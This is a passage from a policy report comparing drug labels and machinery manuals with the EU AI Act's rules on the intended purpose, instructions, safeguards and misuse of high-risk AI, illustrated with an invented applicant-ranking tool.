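| Limitations of use | Groups for whom evidence is lacking; situations for which doctors should reserve the drug | Only for severe cases, after other treatments have failed |
| Dosage | Dose, range, upper limit, adjustments for particular patients | 10 mg four times a day, or 20 mg for some patients |
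| Contraindications | Situations in which the risk clearly outweighs any benefit | Patients who take certain other drugs, such as the antibiotic erythromycin, or have certain illnesses |
| Warnings and precautions | Other serious hazards; tests and monitoring | Record the heart's electrical activity before prescribing |
| Adverse reactions | Side effects and how often they occur | Diarrhoea, abdominal pain, nausea, headache |
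| Specific populations | Pregnancy, breastfeeding, children, older people | Safety and effectiveness in children not established |
| Clinical studies | The trials behind the indications | Trials in adults with night-time heartburn |

The limitation and the heart test come from an FDA warning issued early that year. Gottlieb (2000) reported the warning in *FDA tells doctors to use heartburn drug as last resort*.

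A doctor can check most of these entries against an individual patient, for example by asking whether the patient takes erythromycin. The rule also forbids the manufacturer from implying a use elsewhere in the label if the indications section doesn't list it. The EU's AI Act also addresses developers who suggest extra uses, but it takes the opposite approach and lets their sales material widen the system's intended purpose.

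### How much evidence each entry needs

The rule requires the strongest evidence for an indication, which the manufacturer must support with "adequate and well-controlled studies". This broadly means trials that compare the drug with a placebo or another treatment and guard against bias. Researchers also tried cisapride for indigestion, constipation and several other complaints. According to *Systematic review*, a survey of the heart safety of cisapride and related drugs, the evidence was strong enough for approval only for night-time heartburn.

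Under the rule, manufacturers may list only known hazards as contraindications, not "theoretical possibilities". For example, they should not list severe allergy unless a severe allergic reaction to the drug has occurred. If they know of no contraindications, they must write "None."

A warning requires less evidence than an approved use. The manufacturer must add one as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes a serious hazard, even if nobody has proved it. An ordinary side effect can be listed if there is "some basis to believe" that the drug causes it.

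These thresholds roughly match the harm a mistake would do. An unfounded indication exposes patients to a drug that may not work, and an unfounded contraindication denies treatment to people it would have helped. An unfounded warning does less harm because the doctor can still decide whether to prescribe the drug.

The rule also requires manufacturers to disclose what they don't know. If nobody has shown that a drug works in children, the label must normally state that "safety and effectiveness in pediatric patients have not been established." A similar standard sentence applies to drugs whose trials included too few people over 65, and the pregnancy section must say so if there are no human data. Colorado's act on automated decisions has no such requirement.

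Where the data allow, the label must also give the rate of each common side effect in the trials beside the rate among people who took the placebo or comparison drug. If 14% of patients on a drug have headaches, a doctor needs to know whether the rate on placebo was 3% or 13%.

Some label entries concern uses that the FDA never approved. If doctors commonly prescribe a drug for a condition, but the evidence shows that it doesn't work or that its risks generally outweigh its benefits for that condition, the FDA may require the label to say that evidence for the use is lacking. It may also require a specific warning if a common unapproved use is dangerous. This resembles the AI Act's duty to warn of foreseeable misuse, except that with drugs a regulator can decide which misuse the label must mention.

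### How the text changes after approval

The manufacturer drafts the label and the FDA approves it, according to *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model*, a paper on extracting side effects from labels. If new information makes the label inaccurate, false or misleading, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Labeling Requirements for Prescription Drugs and/or Insulin* requires the manufacturer to update it. Since 2007 the FDA has also been able to order safety changes to labels.

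Labels need these changes because trials are too small to reveal rare harms. Suppose that a drug harms a share p of patients. The chance that a trial of n patients includes no case at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a side effect occurs at a rate of 3/n, a trial of n patients has about a 5% chance of producing no cases. A trial of 3,000 patients without a single case therefore shows only that the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, it could still harm several hundred of them.

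Cisapride followed this pattern. *Systematic review* describes early data on more than 23,000 patients in which the drug looked remarkably safe. The most common complaint was diarrhoea, at 4.1%. A later study of almost 37,000 patients in Britain and Canada found no clear excess of serious heart rhythm disorders, but its margin of error was too wide to rule out a large one.

Safety problems are often discovered after a drug goes on sale. *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation* (Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which this happened with 32% of one group of FDA-approved drugs.

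### Do doctors keep to the approved uses?

Doctors may prescribe an approved drug off-label, for a use, dose or patient group that its label doesn't list, and they often do. The standard estimate of how often comes from Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*. They used a nationally representative 2001 survey of American doctors to see what 160 common drugs had been prescribed for, and sorted the uses into approved, off-label with strong scientific support, and off-label with little or none.

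About 21% of uses were off-label, meaning unapproved, and 73% of those had little or no scientific support. The off-label share varied widely by drug and was 83% for gabapentin, an epilepsy drug. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, noted that only 4% of the off-label uses of psychiatric drugs had strong support.

Newer figures for particular drugs and patients are no lower. The FDA approved trazodone in 1981 for depression only. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) estimates that Americans filled 24 million prescriptions for it in 2019 and that at least 85% were off-label, mostly for insomnia and anxiety. *Analysis of off-label drug use and its influencing factors in pediatric patients* cites a 2024 estimate that 46% of children in hospital worldwide receive an off-label prescription. Much of this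 is hard to avoid because a doctor may have no drug with an approved use in children.

*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale et al., 2016) examined whether off-label prescribing harms patients, following 46,021 adults in Quebec through 151,305 new prescriptions. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site, about 12% of the prescriptions were off-label, and four-fifths of those lacked strong evidence.

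| Type of use | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Risk compared with approved use, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 12.5 | 1 |
| All off-label | 19.7 | 1.44 (95% interval 1.30–1.60) |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37–1.72) |
| Off-label with strong evidence | Not given | 1.10 (0.88–1.38) |

In the last row, patients whose off-label treatment had good evidence behind it did about as well as patients on approved treatments, so good evidence seems to have mattered more than FDA approval. But this group was fairly small, at about 3,400 prescriptions, and the interval includes a risk more than a third higher. The study also couldn't assign treatments at random, and doctors may turn to off-label drugs when approved ones have failed, in patients who may be sicker to begin with.

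A smaller Italian study, *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, found no overall difference. Among 230 children, 13.0% of off-label prescriptions and 13.4% of approved ones led to an adverse reaction. Children on two or three off-label drugs had far more reactions, but they were probably also the hardest to treat.

### Do doctors obey a warning?

In June 1998 the FDA strengthened cisapride's boxed warning to rule out its use in patients who took certain other drugs or had certain illnesses, because they could develop a fatal heart rhythm. The manufacturer wrote to doctors about the change. In *Contraindicated use of cisapride*, Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000) compared the year before the change with the year after, using the records of two managed care organisations and one state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes.

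| Share of cisapride users who should not have received it | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Managed care organisation A | 26% | 24% |
| Managed care organisation B | 30% | 28% |
| State Medicaid programme | 60% | 58% |

The specific, prominent warning about sudden death changed almost nothing. Patients who started the drug after the warning fared little better than those already on it, so habit doesn't explain the result. The number of users in the study fell by about a tenth, from 24,840 to 22,459. Doctors may have become slightly warier of the drug in general without getting much better at avoiding it for the patients in danger.

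A simple comparison of two years would miss the warning's effect if contraindicated use had been rising before June 1998 and the warning stopped the rise. But before-and-after studies usually overstate a warning's effect, because they include declines that had already begun.

A second study, described by the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, gives a much lower figure. Of 131,485 cisapride prescriptions issued after warnings began to appear in the label, 3.4% overlapped with a prescription for a drug that the label said not to combine with cisapride. This study counted prescriptions instead of patients, and only dangerous drug combinations, whereas Smalley and colleagues also counted illnesses that made cisapride dangerous. In half of the overlapping cases, the same doctor had prescribed both drugs, so those doctors can't have been unaware of the other prescription.

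The FDA tried once more in early 2000, with the warning that Gottlieb reported. In March it announced that marketing would stop. Public Citizen's *Letter Requesting Ban on Cisapride (Propulsid)*, from a consumer group, put the total of reported US deaths from heart rhythm disorders or cardiac arrest in people taking the drug at 103, including 23 since the start of the year. (A report doesn't prove that the drug caused the death.)

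Doctors seem particularly unlikely to follow label instructions for ongoing monitoring. Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, could destroy the liver, and the FDA intervened four times to make doctors test for damage. Worst Pills, Best Pills reports that the share of patients tested before starting the drug rose from 15% to 45%. But only 33% had a follow-up test after a month, and 13% after five months of continuous use. Fewer than 5% had every test the label required.

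### What works better than a notice

Cisapride and troglitazone are famous failures, so they may give too bleak a picture. American Medical News (2012) covered a systematic review of 49 studies of FDA risk communications about 16 drugs or drug classes. Some warnings had strong, immediate effects, while many had delayed effects or none. Clear messages that the FDA repeated over time worked best. Advice to monitor patients more closely mostly led doctors to prescribe the drug less, and monitoring rose only modestly and briefly. Warnings about one group of patients often changed the treatment of other groups too.

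Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing*, compared UK drug warnings by the percentage change in prescribing after each one. For each warning, they fitted a trend to earlier prescribing, extended it for a year, and checked the prediction against what doctors prescribed. If the trend predicted 1,000 prescriptions a month and doctors wrote 890, the change is −11%.

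| What the regulator did | Average change in prescribing after a year |
|---|---|
| Withdrew the drug | −78% |
| Restricted or changed its indications | −34% |
| Asked doctors to "be aware" of a risk | −11% |
| Communicated by letter to each doctor | −47% |
| Communicated in a drug bulletin | −13% |

The Scottish study *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* found much stronger evidence of an effect for a 2004 warning about antipsychotics in dementia than for a 2009 one. This supports the view that doctors respond to instructions and ignore information, though the two warnings differed markedly in design and in how the regulator sent them out.

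Other evidence suggests that advisories have only a small effect on prescribing. Morrow and colleagues studied 24 advisories in Canada, Denmark, the UK and the US, and compared each with a country or period without one. The 20 advisories that didn't concern dosage reduced prescribing by an average of 5.8%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 10.9%. The data did not show a larger reduction for advisories with explicit advice on prescribing.

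The smaller average is probably closer to the effect of an ordinary advisory. Most of the British studies covered four heavily studied drug classes, and Weatherburn and colleagues rated most of the studies at high risk of bias, because news of a danger often reaches doctors before the official warning. Studies with weaker methods also tend to report larger effects. *Impact of Safety-Related Regulatory Action on Clinical Practice*, an earlier review, found intended effects in 72% of simple before-and-after analyses but only 41% of those that allowed for existing trends.

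It is still unclear whether explicit advice works. Morrow and colleagues counted an advisory as explicit even if it only recommended considering the risk when prescribing, which is much weaker than an instruction. But the cisapride label named the drugs and illnesses to avoid, and doctors still prescribed it to the wrong patients, so precise wording clearly isn't enough, though it may be necessary.

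Requiring doctors to confirm the intended use when they prescribe a drug seems to limit off-label use more than a label alone. *The Prevalence and Cost of Unapproved Uses of Top-Selling Orphan Drugs* tracked a lidocaine patch that the FDA had approved for nerve pain after shingles. About 82% of its use was for other purposes. In May 2004 PACE, a Pennsylvania programme that pays for older people's medicines, began to require doctors to confirm that they were prescribing the patch for its approved use. The patch had the same label in both Pennsylvania and New Jersey, but off-label use dropped substantially in PACE and kept rising by about 35 patients a month in New Jersey's programme, which had no such requirement.

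### Too many warnings

The more warnings a label lists, the less attention a doctor can give each one. Jon Duke and colleagues found that drug labels listed about 70 side effects on average (*A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling*, 2011). According to Psychiatric News, they collected all the labels on a federal website on one day in December 2009 and wrote software to extract the side effects.

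The FDA had tried to prevent this with a 2006 reform meant to discourage manufacturers from listing every reported event, however rare or minor. But labels had grown more complex since then, according to a summary of the study on the medical blog Better Health. The reform may not be to blame, because newer drugs go through more rigorous trials and closer surveillance, which turn up more side effects. Manufacturers also have a legal motive to list too much, since a patient can sue over a missing warning.

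Boxed warnings, the most serious kind, are common. *Study of serious adverse drug reactions using FDA-approved drug labeling and MedDRA* found them on 31.5% of 1,164 labels. A doctor who sees them that often will probably stop treating them as exceptional.

Duke's team inferred that excess data may cause overload, which is plausible, but they didn't measure whether doctors understood the longer labels less well. In Psychiatric News' *Drug Labels Suffering From Information Overload*, Duke asked the FDA to make manufacturers keep reassessing side effects that have no clear causal link to the drug, and to define "minor" effects so that manufacturers could leave them out.

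A warning can also do harm by reducing the use of a helpful drug. Prescriptions for varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, fell by 38% in Medicaid. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* links a similar decline among patients of the US veterans' health service to FDA warnings and a label change, though it couldn't separate their effect from that of the service's own safety measures. It concludes that the decline may have harmed public health, presumably because more people kept smoking. Weatherburn and colleagues also found that in the year after a warning, the health problems it aimed to prevent fell by 10%, while unintended ones rose by 7%.

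### What an AI developer can copy

The evidence rules transfer most easily. Nothing about software prevents a regulator from requiring tests behind each stated use, known hazards behind each prohibition, and a fixed sentence wherever tests are missing. With invented figures, the developer of the ranking tool might write:

> Use the tool to rank applicants for junior office jobs. We do not know how well it ranks applicants for manual jobs, or applicants with a disability. Do not use it on scanned CVs, because it then misses one suitable applicant in four. On other files it misses one in ten. Experienced recruiters who read the same files without the tool missed one in twelve.

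The last sentence is modeled on a drug label's comparison with placebo. An employer deciding whether to buy the tool needs this comparison more than any other figure, but Article 13 of the AI Act doesn't require it.

Drug trials are only partly a model for testing AI. A developer can test an applicant-ranking tool on thousands of old job applications in days, without endangering anyone. But the developer rarely learns how the rejected applicants would have done in the job, while a drug trial follows everyone it enrols. In both fields, testing on small groups leaves the true rate of harm or error uncertain. If a tool makes no mistakes with 14 suitable applicants who have a disability, the formula used for rare side effects shows that its true error rate for such applicants could still be as high as 19%.

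A drug also contains the same molecule years after its trial, whereas a developer may retrain a ranking tool every quarter, and each retraining may make the published error rates obsolete. A tool's performance also depends more on where it is used, because CVs and hospital records differ more between cities than human bodies do. An AI label therefore needs a version number beside every figure, and deployers need to repeat the main test on their own data. The list of recent major changes in Highlights would suit software well, though quarterly updates would fill it quickly.

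Drug labels are written for readers who have years of medical training, can lose their licence, and usually decide about one patient at a time. Recruiters have no comparable training or licence, and they may face 400 files in a week. Even doctors overlooked the cisapride warning, so a developer shouldn't expect a sentence in a manual to have much effect. But unlike a tablet maker, a software developer can build some of the limits into the product. A ranking tool can reject a scanned CV, or require the recruiter to confirm the type of job before it shows any scores, much as PACE did with the lidocaine patch.

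Advance approval is the hardest feature of drug labels to copy, because reviewing the text for every AI tool and every update would take a very large staff. Most developers of high-risk AI in the EU will not need it. Requiring fixed sentences about missing evidence would take less work, since a customer can see at once whether the developer has included one saying that evidence is missing for applicants with disabilities. A regulator would still need some way to catch developers who leave the sentence out without having done the tests.

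Drug labels also carry a telephone number for reporting side effects, and by 2014 the FDA was receiving almost a million reports a year. The data are poor. *Database of adverse events associated with drugs and drug combinations* points out that a report covers all the drugs a patient was taking, so it is often unclear which one caused the harm. Still, reported deaths led to cisapride being taken off the market. By contrast, a suitable job applicant whom an AI ranking tool marks low has no symptoms to report and usually never learns that a tool was involved, so the developer and the employer will find such errors only if they look for them.

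They will also need to record what the tool was used for. American doctors generally don't have to write down why they prescribe a drug, which is one reason nobody had systematically studied the harm from off-label use before Eguale and colleagues. Their study was possible because doctors in Quebec must enter the reason for every new prescription, according to The Hospitalist's *An arena of the unknown*. A ranking tool's log could include one extra field for the type of job and decision. An employer could then see how often its recruiters used the tool for warehouse jobs or to choose whom to dismiss.

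## Why does a machinery manual come last among safety measures?

Machine makers have long had to build limits into a product before describing them in writing. ISO 12100, the international standard on designing machinery safely, sets out a three-step method. The designer first removes or reduces hazards through the design itself, then adds guards and protective devices against any remaining danger, and finally tells the user about the residual risk. The standard doesn't accept this information as a substitute for the first two steps.

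ISO 12100 also explains the order. A measure built into the machine will probably keep working, but a guard may fail or someone may bypass it, and the user may not follow the manual.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to apply the three principles "in the order given". It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), which already requires manufacturers to design machinery to prevent dangerous abnormal use.

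### The three steps on a metal press

Suppose a worker places steel sheets by hand in a press, where a ram comes down to bend them and could crush the worker's fingers. The best design keeps hands out of the press, for example with a feeder that pushes the sheets in. Another design makes the ram's stroke so short that no finger fits underneath. The regulation's list of machines with a serious potential risk reflects this second approach by including hand-loaded metal presses only if the moving parts can travel more than 6 mm and move faster than 30 mm a second.

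If the job needs a longer stroke, the manufacturer has to turn to guards. A movable guard with an interlock prevents the press from starting while the guard is open, and stops the ram when someone opens it. If the operator could still reach the ram before it stops, the guard must also stay locked until the danger has passed. A light curtain, which stops the press when a hand breaks its beams, needs enough distance from the ram instead:

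distance ≥ hand speed × stopping time

If a hand moves at 2 metres a second and the press takes 0.3 seconds to stop, the curtain must be at least 60 cm away. Real calculations add a margin for how far a finger can pass between the beams. If any part of the guard or curtain fails, the press must stop or stay off.

Operators sometimes have to adjust the tools with the guard open. For this, the regulation also requires a separate operating mode in which the press moves only while the operator holds down a control, and only under conditions of reduced risk.

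After these measures, the press will still be loud and the sheets will still have sharp edges. The manual is the right place to warn about these residual risks. But a manufacturer that could have fitted a guard and instead just prints "Keep hands clear of the ram" breaks the law, even if every operator reads the warning. Similarly, if operators can be expected to misuse the press by reaching in to straighten a crooked sheet, the manufacturer must first try to make that impossible or harmless.

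Under the regulation, if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every safety objective, the manufacturer must get as close as it can.

### What the manual must contain

Section 1.7.4 of the regulation's Annex III lists 24 items that the instructions must contain where they apply. The items that matter most for comparison with AI follow, with invented entries for the press.

| Item | Example entry |
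|---|---|
| Intended use | "Bending single steel sheets up to 3 mm thick." |
| Ways not to use the machine that experience has shown might occur | "Do not bend two sheets at once. The tools can shatter." |
| Residual risks | "Sheets longer than 2 m swing upwards as they bend and can hit the operator." |
| Protective measures for the user to take | "Wear hearing protection and cut-resistant gloves." |
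| Training, if necessary | "Only staff who have completed our course may change the tools." |
| Accidents, breakdowns and blockages | "If a sheet jams, switch off the press and lock the switch before you free it." |
| Maintenance | "Measure the stopping time every six months. Do not use the press if it exceeds 0.3 seconds." |
| Noise | "84 dB(A) at the operator's position, give or take 3 dB, measured while bending 3 mm steel." |

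The noise entry is the most exacting. The manufacturer must state the sound level at the workstation if it exceeds 70 dB(A), or state that it doesn't. The manufacturer must also give the uncertainty, the operating conditions and the method of measurement. Article 13 of the AI Act requires an accuracy figure for a high-risk system but not the uncertainty of that figure.

The manufacturer must also enable users to test the safety functions, where applicable, and must supply any special equipment and test procedures they need. An AI developer could do something similar by sending each customer sample files with known correct results, but Article 13 does not list this.

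Unlike the AI Act, machinery law defines intended use by the instructions alone, so a brochure showing two sheets in the press would not make pressing two at once an intended use. The brochure would still be unlawful, because sales literature must not contradict the instructions on health and safety.

Manufacturers may supply the manual in digital form. They must then mark on the machine how to find it, let users download and print it, and keep it online for the machine's expected lifetime and at least ten years. If a buyer asks at the time of purchase, the manufacturer must provide a free paper copy within a month. If consumers might use the machine, the essential safety information must come on paper. About 82,000 companies spend between €6.63 billion and €26.5 billion a year on printing instructions, according to tekom Europe's *New Machinery Regulation* (2023), a white paper from an association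 of technical writers. The range is so wide that it can only be a rough guess.

Colombo reports in *Product conformity* that a provisional EU deal of June 2026, covering 20 product laws, takes a similar approach. It would allow digital instructions but require safety information on paper or on the product itself. Parliament and the Council still had to approve the deal at that point.

### Do people read manuals and obey warnings?

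Most people don't read manuals, at least at home. *Life Is Too Short to RTFM* (Blackler, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) found this through questionnaires about everyday products, given to 170 people over seven years, and through diaries and interviews with another 15. Younger and more educated people read manuals less than others did. A press operator, who gets training from an employer, may be more likely to read the manual. A recruiter with a new ranking tool is probably more like someone using a new product at home.

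Experiments on warnings are somewhat more encouraging. *Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?* (Cox, Wogalter and colleagues, 1997), a meta-analysis combining the results of earlier studies, found that warnings made people behave more safely on average, though the results varied a good deal. In *Meta-Analyses of the Effectiveness of Warning Labels*, Argo and Main (2004) looked separately at whether people notice a warning, understand it, remember it, change their view of the danger and comply. A label can easily achieve some of these without getting people to comply. Compliance depended partly on how much trouble it was to follow the warning.

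In *Effects of Cost and Social Influence on Warning Compliance*, Wogalter, Allison and McKnight (1989) had volunteers mix chemicals using instructions that warned them to wear a mask and gloves. More of them complied when the equipment was close at hand than when they had to go and get it. They also tended to copy another participant, who was secretly working for the researchers.

For software, this suggests showing a warning at the moment it matters, next to an easy way to comply. A recruiter who uploads a scanned CV could see "This tool misreads scans" beside a button that asks the applicant for a text file. That should work better than the same sentence on page 12 of the instructions. (If the tool can detect a scan, of course, it could also refuse it.)

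Guards do not always work either. In 2006 the HVBG, then the umbrella body of Germany's industrial accident insurers, published *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, a study of tampering with safety devices. It estimated that workers permanently or occasionally bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, and linked roughly a quarter of accidents at machines to tampering. These estimates are approximate because they rest largely on reports from safety specialists. Workers usually bypassed guards to get the work done. The guards slowed them down or blocked their view, and many machines had no practical way to set up the tools or clear a fault with the guard in place.

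That finding explains why the regulation requires guards that are not easy to bypass and a separate operating mode for work with an open guard. It also supports putting design ahead of guards, since a hazard removed by design needs no guard that someone could bypass.

### The same order in the AI Act

Article 9(5) of the AI Act applies this sequence to high-risk AI systems. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. For risks they cannot eliminate, they must adopt mitigation and control measures where appropriate. They must also supply the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, train deployers. The risk that remains must be acceptable.

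The wording is slightly weaker than in machinery law, because Article 9(5) lists the required measures without saying "in the order given". A developer that argued this lets it pick the cheapest measure should lose, since the Act requires design changes wherever they are technically feasible and does not let an entry in the instructions replace them. The words "eliminate or reduce" are a bigger loophole. A developer could reduce a risk a little through design and disclose the rest, provided the remaining risk is acceptable, which for most systems the developer judges first.

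The table applies the order to the applicant-ranking tool.

| Risk | Design | Safeguard | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool marks down people who write in a second language | Retrain it to ignore small grammatical errors | Give no mark when the tool is unsure | "The tool misses 22% of suitable applicants in this group." |
| It misreads scanned CVs | Improve how it reads scans | Refuse scans | "Do not upload scans." |
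| Managers use it to choose whom to dismiss | Accept only files that applicants submit for an open vacancy | Give accounts only to recruiters | "Do not use the tool on existing staff." |
| Recruiters read only the top of the list | Show unranked groups instead of a list | Block rejection until a recruiter has opened the file | "Read every file marked low." |

Most AI documentation consists of sentences like those in the last column. For scans, dismissals and unread files, the alternatives are ordinary software features, and a developer would struggle to claim that they weren't feasible. For the language problem, however, retraining may remove only part of the gap, in which case the figure in the instructions describes a true residual risk.

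### Abstaining, refusing and limiting access

The developer can calculate how much reading recruiters would have to do if the tool gave no mark in doubtful cases, which researchers call abstaining. In the earlier invented test, the tool marked 2,000 of 4,000 files low and so lost 80 of the 800 suitable applicants. Suppose the developer changes it to give no mark to the 500 files closest to the cut-off for a low mark, and these include 50 of the 80. The tool then loses 30 suitable applicants, or about 4% instead of 10%, provided that recruiters judge the unmarked files correctly. At three minutes per file, recruiters would need 25 hours to read those 500 files, compared with 100 hours to read all 2,000 files originally marked low, as the instructions require.

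This works only if the tool has low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. If it confidently gives very low scores to people who write in a second language, their files will be far below the cut-off, and abstaining will mostly help other applicants. So the developer has to check the result for each group.

Refusing inputs has a similar weakness, because the software must first recognise what to refuse. A steel guard blocks every hand, but a tool designed to refuse CVs for warehouse jobs will let some through and turn away some for office jobs by mistake. Limiting access is cruder but more dependable, because a manager without an account can't misuse the tool. A developer will want both, and will still need to state how often the refusals fail.

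EU law already requires technical safeguards against one kind of AI misuse. The ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images also covers systems built for other purposes if they foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. A recital to the 2026 amendments lists examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering its output, restricting its use and detecting abuse. The safeguards must reflect the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways round them, so a sentence in a usage policy wouldn't be enough on its own. The recital doesn't interpret Article 9(5), but it makes it harder for developers of other systems to argue that such techniques are infeasible.

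The German study suggests one more precaution, a test mode for out-of-scope uses. People bypass a guard when it stops them doing legitimate work, and some out-of-scope uses of AI are legitimate. For instance, an employer may want to find out whether the ranking tool works for warehouse jobs. If the tool simply refuses, someone will probably relabel the vacancy as an office job. A test mode could score old applications and show the results to the person running the test, without affecting any live applicant. It would serve the same purpose as the slow mode on a press, which creeps forward while the operator holds down a button.

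### Why the EU moved machinery out of the main AI regime

Some machines now depend on AI for safety. For example, a camera with a trained model might stop the ram of a press when it detects a hand. Until July 2026, the AI Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply directly to such systems. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, and Articles 9 and 13 are not among them.

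The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a web page that reproduces the amending text, these rules must reflect the "relevant requirements" from the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 9 and 13, and from the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

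The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to each one and can extend that by another two, so the Commission should finish them by about the start of April 2028.

The rules will affect few machines at first. A UK government memorandum explains the threshold in the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from the Department for the Economy in Northern Ireland, where EU machinery law still applies. The AI must affect safety, and the product must be on the regulation's list of those that normally need an outside assessment, even if the manufacturer can avoid one by following harmonised standards. After talking to industry, the UK government thinks relatively few machines currently qualify.

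### The manual of an AI-driven press until 2028

From January 2027, the manual of the press with the camera must cover the items in section 1.7.4. None of them mentions the accuracy of an AI system, its training data or its performance for particular groups. But the item on residual risks arguably covers most of what an operator needs. Imagine that the manufacturer drafts this entry:

> The camera fails to recognise one gloved hand in 2,000. Keep your hands clear of the ram.

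An operator who reaches in 400 times a shift would on average have a hand go unrecognised every five shifts. That failure rate shows that the manufacturer has skipped a step in the three-step rule. A light curtain detects gloved hands as well as bare ones, so the manufacturer must fit one and can use the camera only as an addition. The rule already requires this, without any delegated act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the regulation's essential safety requirements apply in full even though no machinery standards for AI exist yet.

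In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards to show that the AI in a machine conforms, but most of those are also unfinished. The lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) still advise manufacturers to carry out their risk assessment against current technical standards, and to follow the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

It is also unclear whether anyone outside the company will check the camera. The regulation always requires an outside assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", but this may not include a model that stops learning before the sale. If it doesn't, the camera probably counts as an ordinary device for detecting people, which the manufacturer can assess itself if it follows a suitable harmonised standard. Industry associations complain in the *Joint industry position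 cybersecurity AI related provisions* that different readings of the scope can significantly affect how they design a machine. They asked the Commission to postpone the outside assessments until at least 24 months after its official guide settles the matter. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) strongly opposes the delay.

### For and against the move

The main argument for the change is that manufacturers would otherwise have to follow two overlapping laws for one machine. EUROGIP, which follows workplace risks in Europe, says manufacturers should no longer have to assess an AI safety component under one law and the complete machine under another. Businesses in Belfast raised the same worry about multiple regimes with the UK government. A single manual that lists the camera's limits beside the other residual risks would also be easier for an operator to use than two documents. However,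 the AI Act would have let manufacturers combine much of the paperwork, so the saving may be modest.

Ståhl and Romani (2026) put the trade unions' case against the change in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to detect a colleague and never triggers the emergency brake. The driver stops in time, but nobody can establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They argue that the change leaves machinery without equivalent AI rules until the delegated acts arrive. They also argue that standards can't fill the gap, because a standard can only explain how to meet a legal requirement, not create one.

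They are right about standards, but the gap is smaller than they suggest. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties for all regulated products to August 2028, so those duties would not have applied to AI in machines before then even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The Machinery Regulation also covers AI. Its rules for self-evolving systems require software that performs a safety function to record data about its safety decisions, and manufacturers must make sure that this data is kept for a year. But the data serves only to prove conformity to an authority that asks for it, and the forklift driver and the safety representative have no right to see it.

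Their stronger objection is that nobody yet knows what the new rules will contain. The Department for the Economy notes that the Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus did not include the machinery amendments, and that the Commission did no separate impact assessment. According to the UK memorandum, the Commission may be able to adapt the requirements to the sector. The adapted rules could require the manual to state how often the system misses gloved hands, or they could impose only a general duty to describe residual risks, which the manual already does.

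The list of what the delegated acts must reflect also leaves out Article 26 of the AI Act, which will require deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions. A factory that ignored the camera's stated limits would instead be held responsible under workplace safety law.

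## Who is responsible when a system is used outside its stated purpose?

Suppose an employer subscribes to a writing assistant that the developer advertises for letters, reports and emails. A personnel manager pastes in 200 CVs, asks for a ranking and interviews the top ten. The assistant ranks a well-qualified applicant 140th because she writes in her second language. She finds out and wants to hold someone responsible. The employer chose to use the assistant this way, but the developer could have foreseen that some customer would try it.

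Under some laws, responsibility depends mainly on the purpose the developer stated, and under others on the use the developer could foresee.

### The EU turns the employer into the provider

Article 26 of the AI Act lists the duties of organisations that deploy high-risk systems. They must take measures to use the system according to its instructions, and must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months and tell job applicants that they are using such a system. If they have reason to think that even correct use of the system may endanger people's health, safety or rights, they must stop using it and inform the developer and the authorities.

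A writing assistant is not high-risk as long as its stated purpose is writing letters. But under Article 25(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, a deployer who modifies a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its provider. An employer who used the assistant to rank job applicants would then have to test how accurately it ranks them, manage the risks, write the technical documentation, certify the system and register it. Hardly any employer would do this to sort 200 CVs, so in practice the rule should lead employers to buy a tool built for hiring or read the CVs themselves.

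The wording is awkward because the intended purpose is by definition whatever the provider specifies, and an employer can't change what the provider specified. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, concludes that using a general-purpose system in a high-risk area would "likely" count as modifying its purpose. That must be broadly right, since otherwise the rule would almost never apply to deployers. It is less clear whether a manager's one-off experiment is enough, or whether there must be a practice that the employer knows about and tolerates.

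The rule also covers only systems that were not already high-risk. If another employer uses an applicant-ranking tool to choose whom to dismiss, against the tool's instructions, that employer breaches Article 26 but probably does not become the provider. A separate rule covers "substantial modification" of high-risk systems, but the Act defines this as a change to the system, and the employer has changed only how it uses the system. An employer can therefore have heavier duties for misusing a writing assistant than for misusing a tool that the Act already classifies as high-risk.

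### When the first provider must help

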